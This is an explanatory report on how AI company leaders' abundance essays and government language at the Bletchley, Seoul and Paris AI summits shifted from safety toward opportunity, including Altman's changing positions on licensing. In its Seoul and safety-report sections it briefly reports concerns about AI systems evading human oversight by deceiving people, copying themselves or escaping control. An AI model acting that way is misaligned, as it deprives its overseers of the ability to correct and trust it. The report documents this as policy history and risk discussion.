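# AI company leaders' abundance essays and the 2025 turn from safety to opportunity

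## What are the abundance essays, and what turn are they linked to?

Abundance essays are public texts in which the head of an AI company writes mainly about the prosperity, health or scientific progress that advanced AI could bring. The best-known examples appeared between September 2024 and July 2025. Sam Altman of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, wrote three of them. Dario Amodei of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wrote one, and so did Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, which owns Facebook.

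Over roughly the same period, governments changed how they talked about AI. At the first international AI summit, hosted by Britain in 2023, officials treated advanced AI chiefly as a danger to contain. By early 2025, many of them, along with many company leaders, spoke instead of growth, investment and national advantage. This change in language is the turn from safety to opportunity, and it was most visible at the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025. The essays and the turn came so close together that either could have contributed to the other, or both could have had another cause.

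### From the extinction statement to Paris

Altman and Amodei had earlier signed a very different kind of text. On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from AI, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the danger of human extinction from AI should be "a global priority", like reducing the dangers of pandemics and nuclear war. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) named Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, first among the notable signatories, and noted that no leader from Meta had signed. The signatories listed under the center's *Statement on AI Risk* also include Mustafa Suleyman, then head of Inflection AI, Emad Mostaque, then head of Stability AI, and Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer.

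Two months before, the Future of Life Institute, another non-profit, had published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in the development of the next generation of AI systems. Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak signed it, as had more than 30,000 others by September 2023, according to the institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation on Advanced AI* (2023). Altman did not sign, and complained that the letter lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause". Meyer (2023), in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers*, found that many leading figures who had not signed the first letter signed the second, which called for neither a pause nor any other measure.

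Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, defended the statement's brevity, saying that in a longer text the core message can get lost and people find small details to object to. He hoped policy ideas would follow. In *Statement on AI Extinction*, the post announcing the release, the organisers wrote that they wanted to move the subject further into the Overton window, the range of opinions people can voice in public without seeming eccentric. Meyer, less charitably, thought the lack of detail attracted company leaders such as Altman because it played up the power of their technology and left their future options open. That is a guess about motive, and the text fits Hendrycks's account equally well. In 2023, the company heads publicly agreed on how grave the danger was without agreeing on any particular step against it.

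Twenty-one months later, the French hosts of the Paris summit chose another theme. The French Foreign Ministry's *AI Action Summit* (2025) gave the official aim as "more sustainable AI working for collective progress and in the public interest". The programme had five headings: public service AI, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust in AI (which included safety), and global governance. *France's AI Action Summit*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, described "a significant narrative shift" from the earlier summits, evident in the change of name from safety to action, and took "action" to mean adoption of AI. Besides promoting business, the organisers wanted to reduce AI's environmental impact and widen access to it, aims that don't fit well with talk of either catastrophe or growth.

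### The essays in order

The main texts are these:

- *The Intelligence Age*, by Altman, 23 September 2024. AI will bring enormous prosperity if the world builds enough computing power. Superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work, could be "a few thousand days" away, a phrase that supplied the headline for Morris (2024), in *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence could be just 'a few thousand days' away*.
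- *Machines of Loving Grace*, by Amodei, October 2024. Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace*, sketches what could go right in the five to ten years after powerful AI arrives, in fields from biology to government, and suggests that the great discoveries in biology could come ten or more times faster.
- *Three Observations*, by Altman, 9 February 2025. In *Three Observations* he holds that the cost of a given level of AI falls about tenfold a year, and that by 2035 anyone should be able to call on as much intellectual capacity as everyone alive in 2025 has together.
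- *The Gentle Singularity*, by Altman, 10 June 2025. Altman (2025) writes that the takeoff toward superintelligence has begun, that intelligence and energy will become abundant in the 2030s, and that people will adapt.
- *Personal Superintelligence*, by Zuckerberg, 30 July 2025. In Meta's *Personal Superintelligence* he proposes that everyone should have a superintelligence of their own to pursue their own goals, and contrasts this with using it centrally to automate all valuable work.

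Two of the five essays came out months before the Paris summit, and one came out the day before it opened. *The Gentle Singularity* and *Personal Superintelligence* came out months after the summit, so they can't have caused what ministers said there, though they may have helped keep the new language in use. Zuckerberg's essay also isn't evidence that he changed his mind, at least judging by the 2023 statement, which he never signed.

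### Frames

The usual unit for comparing a manifesto with a minister's speech is the frame, which both contain. The communication scholar Entman (1993) wrote in *Framing* that to frame is to "select some aspects of a perceived reality and make them more salient", meaning more noticeable or memorable. The selection promotes a particular view of what the problem is, what causes it, who deserves blame or credit, and what people should do, though a text need not cover all four. In Entman's example, American reporters during the cold war picked out civil wars abroad as the problem, identified communist rebels as the cause, condemned them as aggressors, and endorsed American support for the other side.

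Framing can change a decision even when the facts stay the same. Entman cites an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600. When the researchers described the first programme as saving 200 people for certain, 72 percent preferred it to a gamble. When they described the same programme as one under which 400 people would die, 22 percent preferred it. What a frame leaves out can matter as much as what it includes. But Entman cautions that finding a frame in a text does not prove that it influenced readers. This caution applies to the abundance essays, because a phrase that appears in an essay and again in a later speech is a reason to look for a connection but doesn't establish one.

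Three frames recur in the debate over AI policy. In the safety frame, the main purpose of policy is to prevent severe harm from advanced systems. Hendrycks used this frame in the May 2023 press release, when he said the dangers of future AI required as much effort as the world's cooperation against nuclear war.

In the opportunity frame, the main task of policy is to gain growth, jobs and scientific benefits, and the main danger is delay. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told the Paris audience that "the biggest risk could be missing out," Axios reported in *"Don't miss out" replaces "doom is nigh" at Paris' AI summit*.

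In the competition frame, policy is chiefly a contest between countries, usually the United States and China. French President Emmanuel Macron declared on the summit's opening day that France was in the race too and urged businesses to choose Europe, DW (2025) reported.

Real texts mix these framings. Amodei's essay is mostly about benefits, but a passage Lockwood excerpted uses competition framing. In it, Amodei says democracies have to set the terms on which powerful AI enters the world, so that authoritarian states do not overpower them. According to heise online's *OpenAI boss predicts "age of intelligence"*, Altman warned in his first essay that if computing power stays scarce, wars could break out over AI and it could become a tool for the rich. The danger he describes is too little AI, and his remedy is to build more. Pichai's "biggest risk" works the same way. Anyone who counted mentions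 of risk would therefore score both men as cautious. Entman criticised researchers for a similar mistake, tallying positive and negative terms without asking which ones dominate the text.

### Claimed risk, tone and policy ask

A leader's position on AI has at least three parts, which can change independently. One is the risk he claims, meaning how bad the outcome could be and how likely it is. Another is his tone, hopeful or alarmed. The last is his policy ask, meaning what he wants government to do, such as license models, require disclosure, build power plants or stay out of the way. The two open letters of 2023, for example, both warned of catastrophe in a grave tone, but only the pause letter asked for anything specific.

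The essays' change of tone can easily be mistaken for a change of belief. Ars Technica's *What the heck is wrong with our AI overlords?* (2026) summed up *The Gentle Singularity*, which nearly 600,000 people had read, as an argument that AI is "all upside". That is fair about the tone but wrong about what Altman claims, because he writes that the first step should be to solve the alignment problem, that is, to guarantee that AI systems act on what people really want over the long term. However, he does not mention extinction, which was the whole message in 2023. The claimed risk became milder and much less prominent between the two texts, but it did not vanish. A comparison that records only whether each text mentions risk would miss that change.

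Amodei is harder to place by tone alone. He opens his essay by writing that most people underestimate both how good AI could be and how bad its risks could be, and that he expects to keep talking mostly about the risks. In January 2026 he published a sequel warning that humanity was about to receive "almost unimaginable power" and might not be mature enough to handle it, as Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported. His tone seems to swing from alarm to hope and back, but his estimate of the danger may hardly have changed.

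The policy request is the part that most directly concerns governments and the easiest to overlook in an essay about curing disease. A leader can stop asking for regulation while still repeating an old warning, or want stricter rules than before while writing cheerfully about the future.

### Three possible connections

The language at issue comes from a small elite of company heads, ministers, other officials and summit organisers. Researchers, trade unionists and journalists also took part in the debate, often as critics, but they are not part of the elite in this sense because they neither run the companies nor make the policy. One such critic, the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio, complained that the Paris summit had missed its chance to take major risks seriously.

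The essays may have reflected the turn, with leaders adopting language that governments already favoured, or they may have helped drive it. Or the essays and the turn may have had a common cause, such as the cost of data centres or rivalry with China. These explanations lead to different expectations about the order of events, about uptake (officials' traceable use of a leader's words, arguments or proposals), and about the leaders who did not change their tone.

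| If the essays... | Order in time | Uptake by officials | Leaders who kept their tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| reflected the turn | Officials change first, leaders follow | Little; leaders borrow from officials | Those with least to gain from pleasing governments |
| helped drive the turn | Essays first, officials follow | Officials repeat identifiable words or proposals | Officials pass over them and cite the optimists |
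| shared a cause with it | The outside factor first, then both, in either order | Similar themes, few traceable borrowings | Those whom the outside factor affected least |

None of these tests is conclusive. The order of events is the weakest, because company heads and ministers also talk in private, and a leader may publish in September what he has been telling officials since spring. Some observations also fit more than one row. OpenAI executives told Axios that in private meetings in Paris, government leaders cared more about getting large data centres built in their own countries than about safety. If so, the demand for optimism came at least partly from governments, which fits the first and third explanations. However, the executives had an interest in saying this, because OpenAI wanted those data centres.

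Soon after the summit, in Stanford HAI's *AI Action Summit in Paris Highlights A Shifting Policy Landscape* (2025), the political scientist Rob Reich traced the shift to French ambition in AI, the movement for open-source models, and the success of the Chinese company DeepSeek, which had matched leading systems at a fraction of the cost. These causes could also help explain the essays, though Reich did not mention them. DeepSeek can't fully explain the company leaders' turn, however, because its breakthrough came in the winter of 2024–25, after Altman and Amodei had published their first abundance essays.

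The timing of the French preparations makes it harder to argue that the essays set off the change in Paris. According to the French Foreign Ministry, the contact groups that prepared the summit met regularly from the summer of 2024, before *The Intelligence Age* appeared. That doesn't show what the groups had decided by September, and an essay could still have strengthened a tendency already under way. In Washington the sequence was different, because two of the essays were already in print when the new administration took office in January 2025. Vice President JD Vance gave its first public speech on AI at the summit, where he said he had come "to talk about AI opportunity".

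## How did official language change between the 2023 and 2025 AI summits?

From one summit to the next, governments wrote less about risk in the declarations they signed, but they never wrote much about growth. Leaders instead showed their enthusiasm for growth in their Paris speeches, as did several governments in announcements at home in the weeks around the summit.

### Three declarations

Britain hosted the first summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) begins with AI's "enormous global opportunities", but most of it is about dangers. The participants worried most about the "frontier", meaning general-purpose models at least as capable as the most advanced ones of the day. People could deliberately misuse such a model, or its developers could fail to make it act as humans intend. The signatories singled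 out cybersecurity and biotechnology, and wrote that the harm could be "serious, even catastrophic". They did not mention extinction, but their view of the risks is close to the statement the company heads had signed five months earlier.

They made softer promises to identify risks of shared concern, study them together and write national policies to match, while accepting that countries might take different approaches. They also wanted regulation to be "pro-innovation and proportionate", so innovation was part of the official language from the start. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, backed the declaration, and New Zealand joined in October 2024.

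The second summit, held in May 2024, dropped "safety" from its name and was called the AI Seoul Summit. Leaders there adopted the *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (UK government, 2024), which treated safety, innovation and inclusivity as "inter-related goals" and described the problem as a broad spectrum of opportunities and challenges. In South Korea, Maeil Business Newspaper's *Global leaders adopt Seoul Declaration at AI Seoul Summit* rated the agreement on innovation and inclusiveness as the summit's biggest achievement, because Bletchley had focused squarely on safety. Yet the leaders' most concrete commitment still concerned safety. They agreed to support the creation and expansion of AI safety institutes, the government bodies that study and test advanced models, and to build networks between them.

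Only ten countries and the EU signed. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists the same eleven for a session with AI companies at Bletchley. China was not among them, though it sent representatives to Seoul. A day later, 27 countries and the EU signed a separate ministerial statement, according to Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). The language from the second day's talks was blunter than the leaders' had been. The UK government (2024) reported that countries saw severe risks in AI that might "evade human oversight", for instance by deceiving people or copying and adapting itself.

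Companies made the most exacting promise at Seoul. Sixteen, including firms from the United States, China and the Middle East, promised to be open about how they manage the risks of frontier models. The UK government announced that, in the extreme case, they would not develop or deploy a model if they couldn't sufficiently reduce its risks. Bengio welcomed the voluntary promise but said, in remarks carried by Tech Monitor, that regulation would have to accompany it. An update to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that more organisations had joined by 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit opened.

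The Seoul leaders ended by looking forward to "the upcoming AI Action Summit" in France. That title, which omits "safety", was public by 21 May 2024, four months before Altman published *The Intelligence Age*, so the abundance essays did not lead the French to choose it.

The Élysée issued the third text, the *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet*, on 11 February 2025. The main problem it describes is inequality, above all between countries that have the means to build and use AI and countries that don't. Energy use and the future of work come next. The signatories announced a platform and incubator for public-interest AI, welcomed an observatory on AI's energy use and proposed a network of observatories to study its effect on jobs. In a short paragraph on safety, they commended the Bletchley and Seoul summits, noted the voluntary commitments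 made there and promised to keep addressing risks to "information integrity". They didn't mention frontier models, loss of control or catastrophic harm, which had been the main concerns at Bletchley.

Published counts of the signatories differ. CSIS gave 61 countries and regional blocs, and HCAMag's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI* gave 64. The Élysée caused some of the confusion, because its first press version has 73 numbered entries. It lists 57 countries, with Estonia entered twice, and 15 other bodies, including UNESCO, the AI company Hugging Face and the university Sciences Po. The corrected list, in the Élysée's *Déclaration sur une intelligence artificielle durable et inclusive* (2025), adds Cambodia and drops most of the organisations, leaving 58 countries, the European Union and the African Union Commission. The office of the Prime Minister of Canada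 (2025) published the same list in English.

### Word counts

A count of four words makes the drift easier to see. The figures are uses per 1,000 words, with the raw number in brackets.

| Declaration | Length in words | "safety" | "risk" | "innovation" | "growth" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, 2023 | 1,135 | 10.6 (12) | 15.9 (18) | 1.8 (2) | 1.8 (2) |
| Seoul, 2024 | 682 | 11.7 (8) | 5.9 (4) | 4.4 (3) | 0 (0) |
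| Paris, 2025 | 796 | 5.0 (4) | 1.3 (1) | 3.8 (3) | 1.3 (1) |

The count covers each English text from its first sentence to its last, excluding titles, paragraph numbers, footnotes and signatories. Each hyphenated compound counts as one word. Plurals and compounds count as uses of a term, so "risks" and "risk-based" count toward "risk" and "pro-innovation" toward "innovation", but "safe" does not count toward "safety" or "innovative" toward "innovation". The Seoul figures exclude an annex on AI safety science. Including it would raise the figure for "safety".

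The word "risk" changed most, falling by nearly two-thirds between Bletchley and Seoul and almost disappearing by Paris. The only risk mentioned in the Paris statement is to the integrity of information. "Safety" held steady at Seoul, then dropped by more than half in Paris. Two of its four uses there refer to the earlier summits, so the count slightly overstates the statement's attention to safety. The counts for "innovation" and "growth" are too small to support much of a conclusion, but "growth" appears only once in the 796-word Paris declaration, less often than one would expect if the declaration had been written to promote growth. "Opportunity" also became rarer, with three uses at Bletchley, two at Seoul and one in Paris, while "sustainable" rose from three uses to six.

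The signed Paris text reads like a United Nations development document and fits neither the safety frame nor the opportunity frame very well, partly because of who signed it. CSIS noted that Britain had capped its summit at 100 people from 30 countries, while France invited more than 1,000 from over 100 countries, which made consensus much harder. Twenty-two of the 28 Bletchley countries also signed in Paris, but 36 of the Paris signatories had not been at Bletchley, and many of those had more reason to worry about access to AI than about frontier AI. Jessica Galissaire, of the French think tank Renaissance Numérique, told the Euronews reporter Davies in *'Devoid of any meaning'* that when so many countries draft a text, the smallest common denominator often produces platitudes.

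The number of signatories can't fully explain the change, however. The Seoul declaration had only eleven, nearly all of them rich democracies with close ties, and they had already sharply cut their talk of risk.

Altman's *Three Observations* and Vance's speech probably had little influence on the wording of the Paris text. EU member states finished approving the text on the evening of 6 February, according to the Council of the European Union's *End of written procedure* (2025). Altman published his essay on 9 February, and Vance spoke on 11 February.

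### Macron and Vance

Closing the first day of the 2025 summit on 10 February, Macron (2025), in *Déclaration de M. Emmanuel Macron, président de la République, sur l'intelligence artificielle*, announced €109 billion of investment in French AI, much of it for data centres. He said France had 35 sites ready for them and nuclear power to spare, having exported 90 terawatt-hours of electricity the year before. Alluding to Donald Trump's slogan "drill, baby, drill", he said that in France one could simply "plug, baby, plug". He complained that Europe was too slow, and promised to simplify its rules and to approve data centres the way France had rebuilt Notre-Dame after the fire, with one person in charge and a fixed timetable.

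Macron's speech never uses the words "risk" or "safety" in French or English, while "faster" occurs six times in the English part alone. He did set some limits, saying he would continue to defend copyright, human creativity, and children and teenagers. CSIS considered his choice of themes significant because the European Commission had based its approach to AI since 2020 on fundamental rights, safety and trustworthiness, and Macron used none of these to describe the European model.

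Macron was speaking to investors and entrepreneurs that evening, though, and he told them he would take up "smart regulation" with the heads of state and government the next day. He did so in his closing address on 11 February, where he again favoured cutting red tape but argued that people would reject AI as unreliable unless regulation gave them grounds to trust it, as DW's Hallam (2025) reported in *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration*. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Emmanuel Macron at Paris AI summit* lists his messages that day as rapid innovation, trust and international governance. Quoting only the first speech therefore overstates how far he had moved.

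Vance left less room for doubt. In the opening of Vance (2025), in *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris*, he set himself against Bletchley by name, or nearly so. He had not come to talk about AI safety, he told the leaders, "which was the title of the conference a couple of years ago". He went on to make four points:

- American AI would remain the world's gold standard, and the United States the partner of choice for other countries.
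- Excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off.
- AI had to stay free of ideological bias and of use for censorship.
- The administration would pursue a "pro-worker growth path", in which AI makes people more productive and does not replace them.

His most widely quoted line came later. The Washington Times (2025) reported him as saying that the AI future would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety". "It will be won by building", he continued, giving power plants and chip factories as examples.

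In Entman's terms, Vance offered a complete frame. He defined the problem as rules that will stifle a valuable technology, placed the cause largely in Brussels, and proposed to build as the remedy, preferably in America and with American chips. He named two EU laws as burdens on American firms: the Digital Services Act, which governs how online platforms handle content, and the GDPR, which covers data protection. He also suggested that restrictions would favour incumbents. The danger he described came from rivals. He warned that buying cheap technology from an authoritarian regime means "chaining your nation to an authoritarian master", which Hallam took as a reference to China. The speech relies on the competition frame at least as much as on the opportunity frame.

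Vance differed from the company heads on jobs, telling the audience that too many leaders of the AI industry "really miss the point" when they talk about AI replacing workers.

European leaders disagreed with Vance over regulation but moved closer to his position. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, spoke straight after Vance, who had already left. She too was optimistic, CSIS reported, and described leadership in AI as still "up for grabs". The Digital Forensic Research Lab's *AI Summit emphasizes innovation and competition over trust and safety* (2025) called competition the new "North Star" for lawmakers worldwide. Leaders in Paris did talk in those terms, but the description fits poorly with what 58 countries signed.

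### Why the United States and Britain did not sign

The two best-known absentees had different reasons. Pineau, Kar-Gupta and MacAskill reported for Reuters that the American government at first gave no reason. CSIS relayed reports that the government disliked the emphasis on multilateral bodies and the references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. Vance's speech is consistent with those reports, but he did not use it to explain the refusal.

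A British spokesperson made almost the opposite complaint, that the declaration lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not address harder questions about national security. By that account, Britain stayed out because the text had too little about danger. Reuters also reported a less specific explanation from Downing Street, that Britain would sign only what was in its national interest. In *The Paris AI Summit*, Tasioulas, Cofone and Green, three Oxford scholars of AI ethics and law, suspected that Britain wanted to stay in line with Washington and already preferred lighter regulation than the EU's. Both the official explanation and theirs may be true. Three days later, Britain put "security" into the name of its own AI institute, which supports the official one.

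The refusals are therefore weak evidence for the turn from safety to opportunity. If the stated reasons are sincere, one government refused because the statement emphasized inclusion too much, and the other because it emphasized security too little. Wildeford points out in *Ten Takes on the Paris AI Action Summit* that four other Bletchley countries, Israel, Saudi Arabia, the Philippines and Turkey, are also missing from the list of Paris signatories.

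### What governments did at home

Declarations and speeches cost little. Within about a month, London, Washington and Brussels also changed plans, budgets and the names of institutions, and Washington made one more change in June:

- **13 January 2025.** The British government published its AI Opportunities Action Plan, a programme to build computing capacity and spread the use of AI through the economy and public services.
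- **20 and 23 January.** On his first day in office President Trump revoked Joe Biden's 2023 executive order, which had pushed for greater safety checks on AI. Three days later he signed his own, meant, in the words DFRLab quoted, to "enhance America's leadership".
- **11 February.** Von der Leyen announced InvestAI in Paris. The Commission would add €50 billion to the €150 billion that a group of more than 60 companies and investors had pledged. Of the total, €20 billion was for "gigafactories", very large computing centres for training AI models.
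- **14 February.** Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.
- **3 June.** The US Commerce Department turned the American AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Delegates in Paris had already heard rumours of a new name, according to CSIS.

Two of these acts came before the Paris summit, so the summit can't have started the change, though it did draw attention to it. British ministers had commissioned their plan in July 2024, before any of the abundance essays appeared. The American orders followed an election. Tasioulas and colleagues thought Washington was also pushing Europe in the same direction by staying out of joint efforts and threatening tariffs, and they noted that the EU had just abandoned a proposed directive on liability for harm caused by AI.

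The two renamings differ in how they treat harm. "Security" in Britain's new name still refers to severe harm, especially from hostile states and criminals, and fits the reason Britain gave for not signing. Washington's new name replaced the idea of harm altogether with "standards and innovation". A new name doesn't prove that an institute's staff do different work, but it is good evidence of what a government wants others to think the work is for.

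### What remained of the safety agenda

The Paris summit included safety under the heading of trust. The *International AI Safety Report*, which Bengio chaired and about 100 experts wrote, came out on 29 January 2025 so that the summit could draw on it. Governments had commissioned it at Bletchley, with the support of some 30 countries, including France. The 298-page report describes what was known about the risks of general-purpose AI, from help with hacking and biological attacks to systems that escape human control, and treats the speed of future progress as an open question. Wildeford, an AI analyst and forecaster, complained that the hosts pushed this work into one of many side events and otherwise ignored it.

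CSIS counted around 100 such events over some ten days and described researchers and campaigners as having "an entirely separate, although very lively, summit". Some of those events dealt with loss of human control, so safety research and advocacy continued even though safety was no longer the focus of the main summit.

Companies did more to keep their Seoul promises than the speeches suggest. Wildeford listed new safety frameworks from Meta, Amazon, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI before the Paris summit, and judged that every leading developer now had some voluntary commitment. But Mistral, the national champion of France, the host country, had not produced the framework it promised at Seoul. CSIS observed that none of the companies that had produced frameworks presented them at the summit. They showed new products instead, which suggests that some companies were still working on safety in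 February 2025 but no longer thought it was the thing to talk about.

France, India and China also announced counterparts to the safety institutes around this time. Wildeford welcomed them, but with the reservation that the French and Indian ones were mostly joint programmes of existing organisations, with no new resources, and that the Chinese one was a consortium of eight institutions.

### Who welcomed the change, and who didn't

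Opponents of regulation received Vance's speech most warmly. *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda*, from the free-market think tank R Street Institute, praised the speech as a rejection of Europe's risk-averse approach.

Tasioulas and colleagues also called the shift "welcome", but for quite different reasons. They had found the talk of existential threats at Bletchley a distraction, and were glad that governments had turned to human rights, sustainability, inclusion and, especially, the future of work. They credited Vance with raising workers' interests and fair competition, but doubted that his administration would support either with policy. They still considered the summit a missed opportunity because the leading democracies had failed to agree on a common approach to regulation.

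Those who worried most about catastrophe, including Bengio and Amodei, reached the same verdict from the opposite side of the debate. Max Tegmark, the physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, told Davies that the declaration was "a step backwards" and that its weakness had led countries not to sign. His explanation fits Britain's stated reason but not what is known of America's. According to CSIS, his institute had urged countries not to sign. David Leslie of the Alan Turing Institute in London was also disappointed, but about more immediate problems. He thought "action" should include putting right the harms that AI systems were already doing, and he wanted more about poorer countries' access to computing power.

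Much of this disagreement is about whether catastrophic risk deserved the prominence it had at Bletchley. Tasioulas and Oxford colleagues wrote of a "supposed existential threat" and did not argue the point at length. Wildeford's case against them is in effect that if AI is advancing as quickly as Altman, Amodei and Hassabis say, governments may not have many more summits in which to prepare, and spending one on platitudes wastes time they need. This argument depends on the company heads' forecasts, which Tasioulas and colleagues gave no sign of accepting.

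Wildeford agreed with much of Vance's speech, including its complaint about excessive European regulation. He thought French investment in AI was a good thing, and he was glad that Britain and the United States had refused to sign the summit declaration. But he did not expect the new emphasis on opportunity to last. He wrote that the consensus about AI had been different each year since 2022, and he expected it to be quite different again in 2026.

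## How did Sam Altman's public position change between 2023 and 2025?

Sam Altman testified before the US Senate in May 2023 and again in May 2025. In 2023 he proposed that the government license the most powerful AI models. In 2025 a senator asked how harmful it would be to make AI developers wait for government approval, and Altman said it "would be disastrous". This contrast is the main evidence that he reversed his position. It mostly holds up on licensing, but it describes the rest of his writing less well. He was already promising abundance before he proposed licensing, and he still treated alignment as an unsolved problem after he dropped the proposal.

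### Licences and inspectors, 2023

On 24 February 2023, OpenAI published Altman's *Planning for AGI and Beyond*, about artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI systems that are generally smarter than humans. Altman wrote that some people in the field thought the risks were fictitious. OpenAI would be delighted if they were right, he wrote, but it would "operate as if these risks are existential", meaning as if they threatened humanity's survival. He also wrote that a superintelligent system with the wrong goals could do "grievous harm to the world".

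Altman addressed most of his requests to AI companies, including his own. He said they should submit to independent audits before releasing new systems. At some point, he said, the most advanced developers might also need an outside review before they started training a model, and an agreement to limit how fast the computing power used for new models grew. He wanted public standards for when a company should stop a training run or withdraw a model from use. He asked only that governments have insight into training runs above a certain size.

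Altman opened the same February 2023 post with the benefits of AGI, which he said could help humanity by "increasing abundance, turbocharging the global economy" and speeding up science. He thought stopping the technology for good was neither possible nor desirable. He also mentioned, in half a sentence, the danger of an autocratic regime with a decisive lead in superintelligence, which he would write about at length in 2024.

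The Senate hearing on 16 May 2023 was titled "Oversight of A.I.: Rules for Artificial Intelligence" (Hendrix, *Transcript*, 2023). In his written statement, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (2023), Altman called regulation "essential". He wrote that companies working on the most powerful models should have to test them internally and externally before release, and publish the results. To ensure this, he said the government should consider "licensing or registration requirements" for building or releasing models above a set level of ability.

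In the written text, Altman used the mild verb "consider" and proposed no new agency. He went further in person, suggesting a US or global agency that would license the most powerful systems and could "take that license away and ensure compliance with safety standards", according to an Associated Press report carried by Cheddar. DW's *ChatGPT chief urges AI regulation in US Senate testimony* quoted him as saying that the United States should go first, but that "to be effective we do need something global".

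Even at this hearing, Altman said a good deal about the uses of the technology. In his written statement, he cited a landscaper with dyslexia whose AI-assisted emails helped him win a $260,000 contract, and Iceland's efforts to preserve its language. He said the benefits of the tools OpenAI had already released "vastly outweigh the risks", and he promised to work with policymakers to keep the United States in the lead.

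Six days later he published his most demanding proposal, OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), with his co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever. They wrote that AI could exceed expert skill in most fields within ten years, and that the possibility of existential risk made it unwise to wait and react. They wanted the leading developers to coordinate, perhaps by joining a project run by major governments or by agreeing to cap how much AI capability could grow each year.

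They also expected that the world would eventually need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. The new authority would cover any effort above a set threshold of capability or computing power. It could inspect systems, require audits, test whether developers met safety standards, and restrict how widely they deployed a model. Tracking chips and electricity could help inspectors considerably. They suggested that companies first adopt parts of the regime voluntarily and that individual countries then implement it.

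They wanted this regime to be narrow, leaving companies and open-source projects free to build models below the threshold without "burdensome mechanisms like licenses or audits". They considered the risks of 2023's systems comparable to those of other internet technologies. So Altman never asked for licences across the whole industry. Eight days after this post, he signed the extinction statement, which gave a warning but made no proposals.

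### Who controls AI, 2024

By the summer of 2024 Altman was writing about a different danger, authoritarian control of AI. On 25 July he published an op-ed in the Washington Post, which Ma (2024) summarised in *Sam Altman issues call to arms*. He called control of AI the "urgent question of our time" and described two possible futures. In one, the United States and its allies spread the technology and its benefits. In the other, authoritarian governments use it to cement and extend their power. "There is no third option," he wrote. He cited Vladimir Putin's remark that the winner of the AI race would rule the world, and China's plan to lead in AI by 2030.

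In Entman's terms this is the competition frame nearly complete, with a problem, a culprit and a remedy. The remedy had four parts:

- strong security measures, so that a US-led coalition keeps its lead;
- "significantly larger quantities" of infrastructure, from data centres to power plants;
- a "commercial diplomacy policy" with rules on AI exports and foreign investment;
- new ways for the world to set norms for developing and deploying AI, for which he pointed to examples such as ICANN, the non-profit that coordinates internet addresses.

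Altman was still asking for government intervention, and export controls are a heavy form of it. But they fall mainly on foreign rivals and the companies that sell to them, whereas a licence, which is not on Ma's list, would have fallen on OpenAI itself. GZERO Media's *What Sam Altman wants from Washington* found Altman's proposals more detailed than his earlier ones and detected an undertone that "Washington should trust the AI industry to regulate itself".

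Altman was already using the competition frame when he published *The Intelligence Age* two months later, but the essay was much more optimistic in tone. In it, Altman (2024) expected a future "so bright that no one can do it justice" in writing, in which people would eventually fix the climate and discover all of physics. He acknowledged that the challenges were "extremely high-stakes" and that people would have to navigate the risks. But besides the shortage of computing power, the only risk he described was disruption to jobs, and he was reassuring about it. Morris highlighted his remark that nobody today wishes they were a lamplighter.

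About everything else, Altman wrote in his 2024 essay that "deep learning works, and we will solve the remaining problems." Deep learning is the method behind modern AI. In February 2023, he had included the need for new alignment techniques among the remaining problems, but the 2024 essay doesn't contain the words "safety" or "alignment." Axios' *Altman's hazy AI utopia* noted that he didn't bother to counter many experts' continuing fear that a superintelligent AI could turn against its creators.

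Axios also pointed out that OpenAI was reportedly about to raise around $6 billion at a valuation of roughly $150 billion, which gave Altman a reason to advertise how valuable AI would become. But he had investors in 2023 as well. Microsoft had announced a multibillion-dollar investment in OpenAI a month before he wrote that the company would treat the risks as existential. The wish to please investors can explain why he promised prosperity in both years, but not why he stopped pairing the promise with a warning.

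In the essay, Altman writes that "we" need to make computing power abundant, which will take a lot of energy and chips. He makes no request to any government. In May 2023 he had mentioned computing power and energy as things an inspector could monitor, but from 2024 on he talked about the world having too little of them.

### Safety against empowerment, February 2025

On 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit, OpenAI (2025) published a post about its hopes for the event. It wanted to discuss how AI could drive economic growth, and promised recommendations on how Europe could "seize the AI opportunity", but about half the post covered its safety work. OpenAI had written a framework for tracking whether its models could help with hacking or with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, whether they were dangerously persuasive, and how far they could act on their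 own. Since the Seoul summit it had published safety reports on five models, and the American and British safety institutes had evaluated two of its models. OpenAI also said it had signed the Bletchley Declaration, although only governments had done so.

This looks a lot like the first step of the 2023 plan, in which companies voluntarily adopt parts of a future regime, and it is evidence that OpenAI had not simply forgotten about safety. But the next step was for countries to require such practices, and OpenAI did not ask for that in Paris. In an op-ed for Le Monde the same month, Altman asked Europe to allow "innovators to innovate", and he later praised Vance's speech.

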